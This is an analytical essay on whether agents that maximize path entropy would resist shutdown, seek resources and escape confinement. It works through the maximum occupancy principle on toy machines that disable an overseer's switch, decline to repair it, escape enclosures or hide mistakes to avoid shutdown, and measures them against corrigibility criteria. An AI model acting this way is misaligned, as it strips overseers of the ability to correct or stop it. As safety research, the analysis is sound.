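# Whether maximizing future path entropy implies shutdown avoidance and power-seeking

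## Path entropy and the claim that it leads to resisting shutdown

Path entropy measures how many different futures are possible from a given situation and how evenly probability is spread across them. According to some theories of intelligent behaviour, an agent, whether animal or machine, acts to keep its path entropy as high as it can. According to these theories, food, money or points in a game matter only because they keep more futures possible.

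An agent that maximizes only path entropy seems bound to resist shutdown, gather resources and escape confinement. A machine that is off has only one possible future, in which it stays off. Confinement also reduces the number of futures open to an agent, while energy, money and computing power increase it.

This worry resembles instrumental convergence, a more familiar thesis in AI safety that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. That thesis usually concerns goals that nobody has written down, but path entropy has a formula, so one can work out what an agent maximizing it would do and check whether the answer changes under different assumptions.

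### Entropy, from a coin to a path

The Shannon entropy of a set of possible outcomes is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each outcome and the sum runs over all of them. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has two outcomes with probability 1/2 each, which gives 1 bit. A draw from four equally likely cards gives 2 bits. The number of outcomes does not settle the matter alone. If one of the four cards comes up 97% of the time and the other three 1% each, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits, well below that of the fair coin. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero.

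Path entropy is the Shannon entropy of the probability distribution over whole future trajectories from a given state. A walker who tosses a fair coin at each of three forks may take any of eight routes, each with probability 1/8, so the path entropy at the start is 3 bits. In a corridor without forks, the walker has only one route, so the path entropy is zero.

That definition does not specify where the randomness comes from. An agent's path can vary because the agent chooses differently or because its environment changes by chance, and theories differ in how much weight they give each source.

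### States, policies and absorbing states

Most calculations in this area use a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an available action a, and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer also assigns rewards to states or actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

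The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight an agent gives to later steps. Something t steps away counts γ^t times as much as the same thing now. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead keeps about 35% of its weight, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. At γ = 0.99, the same stream of rewards adds up to 100. An agent with a low γ may give little weight to a distant shutdown.

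An absorbing state is one that the agent can never leave. It is the usual model of death and, in AI safety, of shutdown. Only one trajectory follows from it, the one in which nothing changes, so its path entropy is zero. Modelling shutdown this way is contestable because an operator can switch a machine back on.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, came to the idea from thermodynamics. An ordinary entropic force pushes a physical system toward conditions that more microscopic arrangements can realize; it is what makes a stretched polymer chain pull back. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist, and Cameron Freer, a mathematician, replaced momentary arrangements with whole paths of a fixed duration τ, all starting from the system's present state. The path entropy of a state X is then

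Sc(X, τ) = −kB ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

This is the coin formula with an integral over paths x(t) in place of the sum, and with Boltzmann's constant kB to put the result in physical units. The causal entropic force is

F(X₀, τ) = Tc ∇X Sc(X, τ), evaluated at the present state X₀.

The gradient ∇X Sc points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest, and the force pushes the system that way.

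Two free parameters determine the force. The horizon τ sets how far ahead paths count, and whatever happens after τ contributes nothing. The "causal path temperature" Tc sets the force's strength. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, interesting behaviour appeared only when both were large enough for the system. For a pole hinged on a cart, Tc had to be high enough to cover the energy needed to lift the pole, and τ had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle. The force vanishes if τ shrinks to zero, if the dynamics are the same at every position, or if the system and its surroundings are fully deterministic, since a deterministic system has only one path from each state.

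Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that this definition yields no force in the original paper's examples. In discrete time, the path entropy is a sum of one term per step, and each term is the entropy of that step's random noise. If the noise has the same spread everywhere, the sum is the same from every starting point, so the gradient is zero. In continuous time, the integral diverges, and making it finite requires a reference process that the original paper does not specify. Kappen allowed for exceptions, including systems that are only partly observable and walls that absorb whatever hits them (the walls in the paper's examples are elastic).

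The objection weakens the physical demonstrations more than the argument about shutdown. An absorbing wall is a reasonable model of shutdown, and path entropy near such a wall can vary with position even under uniform noise. Still, deriving behaviour from path entropy requires a cleaner formula than the 2013 formula.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, supplied one. Their maximum occupancy principle (MOP) concerns an agent in a Markov decision process, with no reward from outside. The agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

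Vπ(s) = E[ Σ γ^t ( α H(A | s_t) + β H(S′ | s_t, a_t) ) ], starting from s₀ = s

where the sum runs over all future steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. H(A | s_t) is the entropy of the agent's own choice of action, with weight α > 0. H(S′ | s_t, a_t) is the entropy of the next state once the agent has chosen, with weight β ≥ 0. Suppose an agent can always choose among four moves, the world has no noise, and it picks evenly among them. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, each step is worth 2 bits and the whole future is worth 20.

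Only the ratio β/α affects which policy is best, and in a deterministic world β makes no difference, because the second entropy is always zero. In a noisy world β matters a good deal, because an agent with a high β values unpredictability in itself, including unpredictability it can't influence. When α and β are both 1 and there is no discounting, the sum over a fixed number of steps is exactly the path entropy of actions and states together. Other settings give a weighted version.

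Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues justify using entropy, rather than some other count of futures, by starting from the idea that an agent "occupies" more of the space of possible paths when it does something improbable. They require that the gain in occupancy from a step depend only on the step's probability, decrease as that probability rises, and vary smoothly. They also require that the occupancy of a two-step path equal the sum of the occupancies of its steps. Because probabilities multiply along a path while occupancies must add, the only function that meets these conditions is −k ln p, with k positive. Averaging it over outcomes gives entropy. The proof shows that entropy is the right measure if agents pursue occupancy, but it is not evidence that they do.

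An absorbing state has zero value under this formula, whatever the policy, and the paper describes the result as an implicit "survival instinct". Food has no value of its own, but it refills the energy store that lets the agent keep moving.

Both proposals are closely related to empowerment, a measure that artificial life researchers had been studying for years by 2013. When readers of the forum LessWrong discussed the physics paper in a thread titled *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, one suggested "power" as a better word than entropy, and another, from a group working with Daniel Polani, called empowerment an essentially identical concept. But the two measures treat chance differently. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines empowerment as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the state it later senses, which is the most information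 its actions could carry about what it will observe. In an example from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), an agent with four actions that lead reliably to four different outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment. If chance alone decides among four outcomes, the agent has no empowerment, even though the path entropy is 2 bits.

An "entropy-seeking agent" is any agent whose only objective is path entropy in one of the two forms above, the causal entropic force or MOP.

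### The claim about machines

The physics paper does not discuss AI risk. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), published the same day, presented the paper's idea as a single equation that might describe intelligence, with uses in finance and robotics. Wissner-Gross himself connected the idea to AI risk in a 2013 interview with the science and science-fiction site io9, *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*.

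He thought intelligence may emerge from the effort to control the world, or more exactly to control all possible futures. This would reverse the usual story, in which people build a very intelligent machine that then decides to take over the world. He said his theory predicts that AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", and illustrated this with an anecdote about a simulated pogo stick that broke its simulation. He suggested that general intelligence could even be redefined as the physical effect of a process that tries to avoid being boxed. He also found it conceivable that an AI rewriting its own code would drift toward maximizing causal entropy, whatever it started out with.

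When asked whether such a machine would be friendly, he said he had no universal answer yet. The closest example he gave was automated trading, where programs compete for scarce resources and, at high speeds, respond little to the human economy. But he did not think competition was inevitable. He said cooperation should emerge without anyone designing it in when it gives agents more possible futures, and he pointed to a simulation in which this had happened.

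These remarks mix two claims that need different evidence. The first is that an agent with this objective would resist control. The second is that intelligence in general amounts to having this objective, so any sufficiently capable AI would resist control. Someone could accept the first claim based on a short calculation and still consider the second unproven. In the interview, Wissner-Gross offered an analogy and a conjecture for the second claim, but did not derive either claim.

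The conditional claim itself has three parts, which could come apart:

- Avoiding shutdown. The agent chooses actions because they make shutdown less likely. Shutdown does not come up in the interview. The nearest published result is the zero value of absorbing states in MOP, and there the authors have starvation and predators in mind.
- Gathering resources. The agent acquires energy, money or computing power because they widen its later choices. Wissner-Gross and Freer compared entropy-driven agents to biological replicators, with future histories in place of material resources as the thing they compete for. It is a long way from eating when hungry to hoarding without limit, and only the hoarding would deserve the name power-seeking.
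- Escaping confinement. The agent gets past boundaries that people have set for it. This is the part Wissner-Gross asserted outright. It requires that the world outside offer more path entropy than the inside, by enough to make up for the risk of a failed attempt.

### What corrigibility asks

An agent can avoid shutdown in harmless ways, by charging its battery for instance. The behaviour becomes a safety problem when it sets the agent against the people who are meant to oversee it. The standard account of what they need from it is by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of the four authors worked, described corrigibility as a new problem area. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. At a minimum, it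 must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the damage;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

For a shutdown button, they added that the agent should have no incentive to press the button or to get someone else to press it. An agent that found shutdown too attractive might deliberately do harm so that its programmers would press it. The agent should also pursue its normal goal competently when the button has not been pressed. In 2015 they knew of no objective that met all these demands.

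Soares and colleagues wanted agents to have no incentive to resist shutdown, not just an incentive that is held in check. They argued that an agent with penalties for deception added to its goal still has reason to look for forms of influence the penalties don't cover. By this standard, confining an entropy-seeking agent does not make it any more corrigible, even if the confinement works.

Later papers have adjusted the definition. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) applies it to goals, calling a goal corrigible if it gives no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to the goal. This version suits path entropy well, because path entropy is a goal and its formula can be checked for such an incentive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) stays close to the first condition but drops the ban on seeking shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe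 perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

### What could count as evidence

Thorstad also examined the general case for expecting shutdown resistance and found a gap in the informal argument from instrumental convergence. Even if survival would serve one of an agent's goals, the agent may not pursue it, because it may have other goals, such as respect for human preferences, that weigh against doing so. This objection does not apply to an agent that seeks only path entropy, since it has no other goals, but it does apply if a designer combines path entropy with any other goal.

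It therefore makes sense to start with calculation. Given a model of the world, we can calculate whether the objective favours avoiding shutdown, by how much, and which assumptions the result depends on. We cannot determine by calculation alone whether a real system has the objective. The theorems on instrumental convergence, including those about POWER (a measure of how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions), help to show whether path entropy differs from most goals in how much it favours avoiding shutdown.

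Simulations test whether the behaviour appears when an agent has to approximate the formula in a world too complicated to solve by hand. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because the programmer decides what kills the agent and what feeds it. Other experiments use real AI systems, such as language models that researchers told to expect a shutdown. Nobody trained those models to maximize path entropy, so the results bear on the general claim about intelligence but hardly on the conditional claim about agents that maximize path entropy. Thorstad's warning against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task applies to these experiments too.

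To find out whether an entropy-seeking agent could be made safe, researchers would need to modify its objective, for instance by counting other agents' options along with its own, and check each version against the conditions for corrigibility. Evidence that an agent with the original objective resists shutdown does not answer this question.

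## Deriving shutdown avoidance and resource-seeking from the objective

The maximum occupancy principle (MOP) has an exact formula, so we can calculate whether an agent that follows it would resist being switched off. The setting most favourable to the claim that it would is one where shutdown is an absorbing state worth zero, the agent has no other reward, and only the entropy of its own choices counts (α = 1 and β = 0). If the agent did not avoid shutdown even in this setting, the claim would be seriously weakened. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used the same weights in most of their experiments.

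### From the objective to a policy

The value of a state is the entropy of the agent's next choice plus the discounted value of wherever that choice leads. This is MOP's version of the Bellman equation, the standard way of splitting a long sum of future rewards into the present step and everything after it:

V_π(s) = H(A | s) + γ Σ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) V_π(s′), summed over actions a and next states s′

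The first term, H(A | s), reaches its maximum of ln k when the agent chooses evenly among its k actions. Entropy is measured here in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), so the maximum for four actions is ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats, or 2 bits. The second term is the value of the future. When some actions lead to poorer futures than others, the agent can raise this term by choosing those actions less often.

To find the best compromise, let Q(a) = γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) stand for the discounted value of what follows action a. The agent needs probabilities that add up to 1 and maximize

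Σ π(a) [ −ln π(a) + Q(a) ]

The quantity −ln π(a) is the surprise of an action, which is large for actions the agent rarely takes. At the best policy, surprise plus future value must come to the same total for every action. If one action had a higher total than another, the agent could gain by shifting a little probability toward it. Call the common total ln Z. Solving for π and requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 gives the optimal policy and the optimal value:

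π(a | s) = exp( γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ) / Z(s)

V(s) = ln Z(s) = ln Σ exp( γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) )

In each formula the inner sum runs over next states, and in the second the outer sum runs over actions. Z is roughly a weighted count of the agent's options. An action that leads straight to a state with value 0 adds e⁰ = 1 to Z, while one that leads to high-value states adds much more. An action's probability is its share of Z.

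V appears on both sides of its equation, so the usual way to solve it is to guess a value for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side, use the results as new guesses, and repeat. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that this procedure converges to the same solution from any starting guesses, and that no policy does better than the one it yields.

Once the machine is off, its only action is to stay off, which leads back to the same state. The equation then reduces to V = ln exp(γV) = γV, and with γ below 1 the only solution is V = 0. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extended MOP to agents that see only part of their world and also set the value to zero in every state where the agent has run out of energy.

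Zero is also the lowest value any state can have, because entropy is never negative. So unlike an agent with ordinary rewards, which can face a future bad enough that it would prefer to be off, an entropy-seeking agent never has a reason to prefer being off. The worst future it can face is one with no choices, which is equivalent to being off.

### A machine with an off action

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had animals in mind and did not consider a machine with a switch, but their equations cover one. Suppose a machine has four ordinary actions, all of which keep it running and return it to the same state, and a fifth action that turns it off for good. Each ordinary action adds e^(γV) to Z, and the off action adds 1:

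V = ln(4e^(γV) + 1)

At γ = 0.9, iterating from V = 0 gives ln 5 ≈ 1.61, then 2.89, then 4.01, and converges to about 13.863. The agent's probability of switching off at any given step is 1/Z = e^(−V) ≈ 0.00000095, or about one in a million, compared with one in five for an agent that picks among the five actions at random.

The million comes from 4¹⁰. A machine with four safe actions and no off action would gain ln 4 at each step. At γ = 0.9 the discount weights add up to 10, so the machine's value would be 10 ln 4 ≈ 13.863. Adding the off action barely changes this value, and e^(−10 ln 4) is 1 in 4¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

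Counting paths gives a similar number. Suppose the machine makes ten choices, with no discounting and a fixed horizon like the one Wissner-Gross and Freer used. It can follow 1,398,101 different sequences of actions, where a sequence that reaches "off" has no further branches. Path entropy is highest when all of these sequences are equally likely. Only one of them begins with the off action, so an agent that maximizes path entropy over ten steps starts by switching itself off with probability 1 in 1,398,101. The probability is this low because nearly all the paths begin with another action, so the agent needs no special aversion to being off.

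The probability of switching off is never exactly zero, however, for any γ below 1. The surprise of an action grows without limit as its probability shrinks, so an action the agent never took would always be worth taking very occasionally. At the optimum, the surprise of switching off is 13.863 nats, which exactly offsets the future entropy the agent gives up. If the agent made one choice per second, it would turn itself off after about twelve days on average. Having an off action even raises the agent's objective by about 0.00001 nats, because it gives the agent one more option.

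The published theory contains a similar result. In an illustration of the optimal policy, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues considered an action that leads to a state with many options, all of which end in an absorbing state. They noted that the agent should give that action almost zero weight. The number of actions available at the next step can therefore be a poor guide to what the agent will do, because the objective depends on the whole discounted future.

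None of this amounts to resisting anyone, because a conflict requires a second party who wants the machine off. The machine in this example leaves its own off switch alone, as most owners would want. Soares and colleagues asked that a corrigible agent have no incentive to press its own shutdown button, and an agent that presses it once in a million steps comes close to meeting that requirement.

### An overseer with a switch

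Now suppose that an overseer controls the switch and shuts the machine down with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the machine has been doing. The machine again has four ordinary actions, plus a fifth that permanently disables the switch before the overseer can press it at that step. After that, the machine has only the four ordinary actions.

The calculation starts from the end. Call the machine's value after disabling the switch W. Nothing can stop it any more, and it chooses evenly among four actions at every step, so

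W = ln 4 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 13.863

While the switch still works, call the machine's value V. An ordinary action keeps it running with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it off, with value zero. The discounted value of what follows is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 × V = 0.81V. Disabling the switch leads to W with certainty, for a discounted value of 0.9W ≈ 12.477. Putting both into the equation for the optimal value gives

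V = ln(4e^(0.81V) + e^(0.9W))

The solution is V ≈ 12.90. The four ordinary actions together contribute about 138,000 to Z, and disabling the switch contributes 4⁹ = 262,144. The probability of disabling it on the first step is therefore

262,144 / (262,144 + 138,000) ≈ 0.66

An agent that chose at random would disable the switch with probability 0.2. The gap between this agent and an entropy-seeking one widens if we follow each until it disables the switch or the overseer uses it. The entropy-seeking agent disables the switch first about 95% of the time, and the random one about 71% of the time.

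The agent avoids its own off action by odds of a million to one, but at any given step it disables the overseer's switch only two times in three. This is because the off action ends everything at once, whereas an ordinary action in the overseer's presence carries a 10% risk of shutdown, and an agent that survives can disable the switch at the next step. The four ordinary actions also offer variety that a single repeated choice would not. The agent therefore sometimes delays disabling the switch, but it almost always disables it eventually.

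The model's details affect the size of the probability but not the direction of the result. Disabling the switch uses up the fifth action, which leaves the agent with one fewer option. If the disabled switch remained available as a fifth action with no effect, the probability would rise to about 0.76.

This agent fails Soares and colleagues' first condition for corrigibility, which is to tolerate attempts to turn it off. It would also fail the third, which is to repair broken safety measures. Suppose the switch is already broken and the fifth action permanently repairs it, so that the overseer can press it from that step on. The agent's value with a working switch that it cannot disable is ln 4 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 7.30, a little over half its value with a broken switch. At γ = 0.9, it would make the repair with a probability of about 0.035% per step, compared with 20% if it chose at random.

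Yet nothing in these equations refers to an overseer. They would equally describe a machine whose power supply fails permanently with probability 0.1 per step, and whose fifth action connects it permanently to a reliable supply. Every number would stay the same, including the 0.66, so an agent that defies its overseer is solving the same problem as one that sensibly switches to a reliable power supply.

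### Resources and confinement

Resources enter the calculation as additional things the agent could do. Imagine a single, irrevocable choice between two regions, both free of danger. In one the agent will always have m actions, and in the other always n. A region with m actions is worth ln m at every step, so its value is ln m / (1 − γ). Since the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its discounted future value, the odds of choosing the region with m actions are

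exp( γ (ln m − ln n) / (1 − γ) ) = (m/n)^(γ/(1−γ))

At γ = 0.9 the exponent is 9. If one region offers twice as many actions as the other, the odds in its favour are 2⁹ = 512 to 1. Even 10% more actions gives odds of about 2.4 to 1.

The formula depends only on the ratio between the new and old numbers of actions. Going from four actions to eight adds ln 2 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 6.93 nats to the value of the agent's future, and so does going from four million to eight million. The agent would choose either doubling at the same odds of 512 to 1, even though each additional action is worth less than the one before. This suggests that the agent would keep seeking resources rather than stop once it had a certain amount, at least if resources can keep producing distinct new actions without limit.

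Resources can also lengthen the agent's life, as food does in the MOP experiments. If the agent survives each step with probability σ, a region with m actions is worth ln m / (1 − γσ). Suppose the agent must choose between a region with eight actions and a 10% risk of death per step and a region with four actions and no risk. The first is worth 10.94 and the second 13.86, so the agent prefers the smaller, safer region by about 14 to 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues illustrated the same trade-off with two rooms. One had more actions and more varied outcomes, the other had a reliable supply of food, and they pointed out that the agent may prefer the food. An entropy-seeking agent would therefore gather both resources that give it more to do and resources that keep it running, and the formula determines how it would trade one for the other.

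A confined agent faces the same choice, but starts in the smaller region. Suppose it has four actions inside its enclosure and would have eight outside. If it gets one irrevocable chance to leave, the odds that it does are 512 to 1. The preference for leaving grows stronger as the enclosure shrinks. When only one action remains inside, confinement has a value of zero in MOP, the same as shutdown, and the odds in favour of leaving for a region with eight actions rise to 8⁹ to 1, or about 134 million to 1.

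If the exit stays open, so that at every step the confined agent can choose between its four ordinary actions and a fifth that takes it outside permanently, it loses little by waiting. It then leaves with probability 0.43 per step instead of 0.998, compared with 0.2 for an agent choosing at random. After ten steps, the probability that the entropy-seeking agent is outside is more than 99%.

Real escapes can fail, and failure may lead the people in charge to turn the machine off. Let an attempt succeed with probability q and otherwise end in shutdown, and return to the single, irrevocable choice. The agent is more likely to try than to stay if q times the value of the outside exceeds the value of the inside, which happens when

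q > ln n / ln m

An attempt to leave becomes more likely than staying once the chance of success passes a threshold, which does not depend on the discount factor. With four actions inside and eight outside, the threshold is exactly two thirds. At a 90% chance of success, the odds are about 79 to 1 in favour of an attempt, and at 50% they are about 23 to 1 against. With eight actions inside and ten outside, the threshold rises above 90%. An entropy-seeking agent in a roomy, well-guarded enclosure may therefore stay there, even though it would be better off outside.

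A more general result underlies these cases. To prove that the policy these equations yield is optimal, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared a world with a copy that had some of the available actions removed. Removing actions never raised the value of any state. A restriction therefore can't help an entropy-seeking agent unless it also changes something else, such as how long the agent survives.

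### What the derivation assumes

The examples show that a simple, exactly solved version of MOP leads to the behaviour that people feared. They also make it possible to say what the result rests on. An entropy-seeking agent values its own survival if the following premises hold:

- Being off leaves the agent with a single action for ever. The zero value of shutdown follows from this description of the off state, and without it the agent has less to lose.
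- The agent wants path entropy and nothing else. Any other goal could outweigh the figures above.
- The objective counts entropy in absolute terms, so that more available actions mean a higher possible score. If it instead measured how far the agent departs from an even choice among whatever actions it has, being off would be no worse than being on.
- The discount factor is high enough for the future to matter. With γ = 0, the agent would use its own off action one time in five.
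- The agent finds the optimal policy, or something close to it, using an accurate model of its world.

The first premise is easy to overlook. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote report a comparison that Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, drew between MOP and active inference, a theory in which agents act to reach states they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. In active inference, the modeller states the constraint that keeps the agent alive by giving death a low preference, whereas MOP leaves it unstated. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote trace the agent's avoidance of death to how the modeller defines the terminal state, which has a single action that leads back to that state. That avoidance could therefore change if the modeller described the off state differently.

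Deriving resource-gathering from the objective further requires that the resources give the agent additional actions or a longer life, and deriving escape from confinement requires that the larger region not be so dangerous that it cancels the gain. For example, money that an agent cannot spend on anything new adds nothing to its path entropy.

An agent that values survival will act against an overseer only if it also has an action that defeats the switch. Without that action, the value of the machine in the overseer example falls from 12.90 to 7.30. The machine still favours avoiding shutdown, but its four remaining actions all carry the same 10% risk, so it chooses evenly among them. Until the overseer pressed the switch, an observer could not tell it apart from a machine that nobody can switch off. The agent is still not corrigible, because its objective favours resistance even when it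 has no opportunity to resist.

The agent also needs a model of the world in which the switch leads to shutdown. If its model includes the disabling action but leaves out the overseer, the agent treats all five of its actions as safe, and disabling the switch only reduces its options from five to four. The optimal value under this mistaken model is 14.85, and the agent disables the switch with probability 0.09 per step, less than half as often as an agent choosing at random. The same objective therefore gives a probability of 0.66 or 0.09, depending on what the agent believes about the switch. In the MOP paper's predator experiment, the prey knows the predator's exact location at every step because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues included it in the prey's state. An overseer's intentions and the wiring of a switch are harder to observe.

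An agent could learn about the switch, but MOP does not reward learning for its own sake. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a world of five states in which one of the agent's first actions reveals an unknown fact about how that world works. With action entropy and state entropy weighted equally, every optimal policy takes the revealing action with probability 1/3, and otherwise the fact stays undiscovered. One small example can't show how a capable agent would treat evidence about its own off switch, and such an agent would have an indirect reason to look for threats, since avoiding them preserves its later choices. But an agent can value survival without knowing what threatens it, and the objective alone does not provide that knowledge.

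Finally, the overseer in the example presses the switch at random. Real overseers usually have reasons for pressing it, and an agent that understood those reasons could lower its risk of shutdown without tampering with the switch. If it reduced the probability of a press from 0.1 to 0.05 per step, the value of a future with a working switch would rise from 7.30 to 9.56. The agent might achieve this by doing good work or by hiding its mistakes. An entropy-seeking agent would value the two equally if they carried the same risk and left it equally many choices afterwards.

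## Assumptions that change the conclusion

The 0.66 probability of disabling the overseer's switch comes from a model in which shutdown is permanent and worth zero, only the agent's own choices count toward its entropy, and γ is 0.9. Changing one of these assumptions at a time usually strengthens or weakens the agent's avoidance of shutdown, but a few changes reverse it.

### What counts as a path

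Kiefer objected in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that treating death as a state without path entropy makes sense in a toy world but not in a physical one. When an organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and the whole system drifts toward thermal equilibrium, where entropy is highest. The agent causes less of the entropy than before, but the total is higher. Kiefer concluded that death ought to attract an agent that maximizes entropy, unless the agent already distinguishes itself from the world at the start, which Kiefer called a "sense of self".

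The objection fits into MOP's formula. Suppose the world yields h nats of state entropy per step after shutdown, and the objective counts them at full weight (β = 1). The off state is then worth h / (1 − γ) instead of zero. A running machine with four actions in a deterministic world is worth ln 4 / (1 − γ), so it prefers to be off once h exceeds ln 4 ≈ 1.39, whatever the discount factor. If it gets a single, irrevocable choice between running for ever and being off for ever, the odds in favour of off are

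exp( γ (h − ln 4) / (1 − γ) )

At γ = 0.9, the odds are about 32 to 1 against shutdown when h is 1 and about 250 to 1 in favour of shutdown when h is 2.

This calculation assumes that the world contributes no randomness while the machine runs. Noise that continues whether the machine is on or off adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out, so h has to be the extra entropy that shutdown causes. That extra could be large for a body that decays, but I see no general reason to expect it for a computer, which stays in one piece when it is off and gives off less heat than when it is running. The result is also sensitive to what the modeller includes, because physical entropy is so large. One joule of heat released at room temperature raises the entropy of the surroundings by about 2.4 × 10²⁰ nats. If the objective counted thermal disorder at all, the 1.39 nats from the machine's own choices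 would hardly matter, although heat is not the same as unpredictability from one step to the next.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues could reply that what a dead agent's molecules do is not part of the agent's state, so it doesn't count. They define an absorbing state by the agent's available actions and which of its own states can follow, and a dead agent can only "stay" forever. In most of their experiments β is also zero, as Kiefer acknowledged, and a dead agent makes no choices. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's simulation likewise excludes what happens around a dead agent. Two food sources fill and empty at random whether or not the agent is alive, which amounts to about 1 nat per step with their settings, but they fix a dead agent's value at zero whatever the agent believed about the food.

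Accepting this reply to the objection means accepting the objection's main point, that survival doesn't follow from maximizing entropy alone. Survival also depends on whose entropy the modeller decides to count before the calculation begins. If the agent's state included other things that kept moving after the agent stopped, such as the second creature in one of the MOP experiments, being off would not necessarily have zero value.

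For causal entropic forces, the modeller draws the boundary elsewhere. Wissner-Gross and Freer average over the paths of the environment, so those paths do not count separately, but they measure path diversity over every moving part of the system, including parts that the force does not push. In their tool-use puzzle, the force acts on one disc, but the paths of the other discs count too. Path entropy could therefore remain after a machine driven in this way stopped, provided the rest of the system kept moving unpredictably. In the 2013 simulations, none would have remained, because the random kicks reached only the parts that the force acted on.

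The effect of the value assigned to death also depends on whether the rest of the objective adds up gains or costs. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared MOP with active inference, in which each further step of life adds a cost or, at best, nothing. When they set the cost of being dead to zero, agents with fairly random policies rated near-starvation as better than being well fed. When they set it to about 1,382, which corresponds to a one-in-a-million preference for death, the agents lived much longer but kept to a small part of the grid. They settled on 100, at which the agents both explored and avoided death. MOP can safely assign death a value of zero because it adds up gains instead of costs.

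MOP counts paths separately even when they end in the same state. All four ordinary actions in the machine example return it to the same state, so its path entropy comes entirely from choices that have no lasting effect. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that empowerment in a deterministic world depends instead on how many different states the agent can reach by the end of its horizon. The machine with an off action can reach two states, running and off, so its empowerment is ln 2 however far ahead it looks. Without the off action, it can reach only one state, and its empowerment is zero. Being off would then be no worse than being on, so the machine would have no reason to avoid shutdown.

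### Noise and control

When the weights α and β are both 1, a nat of noise counts as much as a nat of choice. For example, an agent might have access to two regions, both free of danger. In the first, it has four actions with reliable results. In the second, it has only two actions, and each moves it at random to one of four places. With α = 1, the first region yields ln 4 per step and the second yields ln 2 + β ln 4.

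With γ = 0.9, an agent with one irrevocable choice favours the controllable region by 512 to 1 when β = 0, favours the noisy region by the same ratio when β = 1, and finds the two equally attractive when β = 0.5. An entropy-seeking agent may therefore give up half of its options for enough randomness. In a simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, however, sufficiently far-sighted agents avoided a noisy room when they could not count on finding food.

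The noise could come from a person. Suppose an operator picks the machine's next state from four possibilities, and the machine can't predict which. With β = 1, the operator's decision is worth ln 4, the same as the machine would gain by choosing among four actions itself, so the machine has no reason to prefer its own control to the operator's. It would appear willing to accept human direction, but only while the operator stays unpredictable. As the machine learns the operator's habits, the entropy of those decisions falls, reaching zero if the operator becomes perfectly predictable.

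Even the risk of shutdown is a source of entropy. When an overseer presses the switch with probability 0.1 at each step, whether the machine survives is a random event with an entropy of 0.325 nats. At β = 1, every ordinary action earns this amount on top of what it earned before:

V = ln(4e^(0.325 + 0.81V) + e^(0.9W))

As before, V is the machine's value while the switch works, and W ≈ 13.863 is its value once it has disabled the switch. The solution is V ≈ 13.09, and the probability of disabling the switch at each step falls from 0.66 to 0.54. The machine still resists shutdown, but less, because disabling the switch also removes some unpredictability from its future.

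A negative β penalizes unpredictability. Kiefer and Ramírez-Ruiz et al. both note that this brings MOP close to empowerment, which measures the variety of what an agent may observe minus the part it cannot control. Kiefer considered a negative β a departure from the spirit of MOP. In this example, the probability of disabling the switch rises to 0.74 at β = −1, so the agent that values control resists its overseer more than the agent that values every kind of variety.

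### How far ahead the agent looks

For the machine with its own off action, the probability of switching off falls from 20% per step at γ = 0 to 5.6% at γ = 0.5 and about one in a million at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5 the equation for the machine's value, V = ln(4e^(V/2) + 1), has the exact solution e^(V/2) = 2 + √5, which gives the 5.6%. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used γ = 0.99, which they interpret as an effective horizon of about 1 / (1 − γ) = 100 steps. The next table gives the results for the machine with its own off action and the machine with an overseer.

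| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon in steps | Chance per step of using its own off action | Chance per step of disabling the overseer's switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.6% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 1 in a million | 66% |
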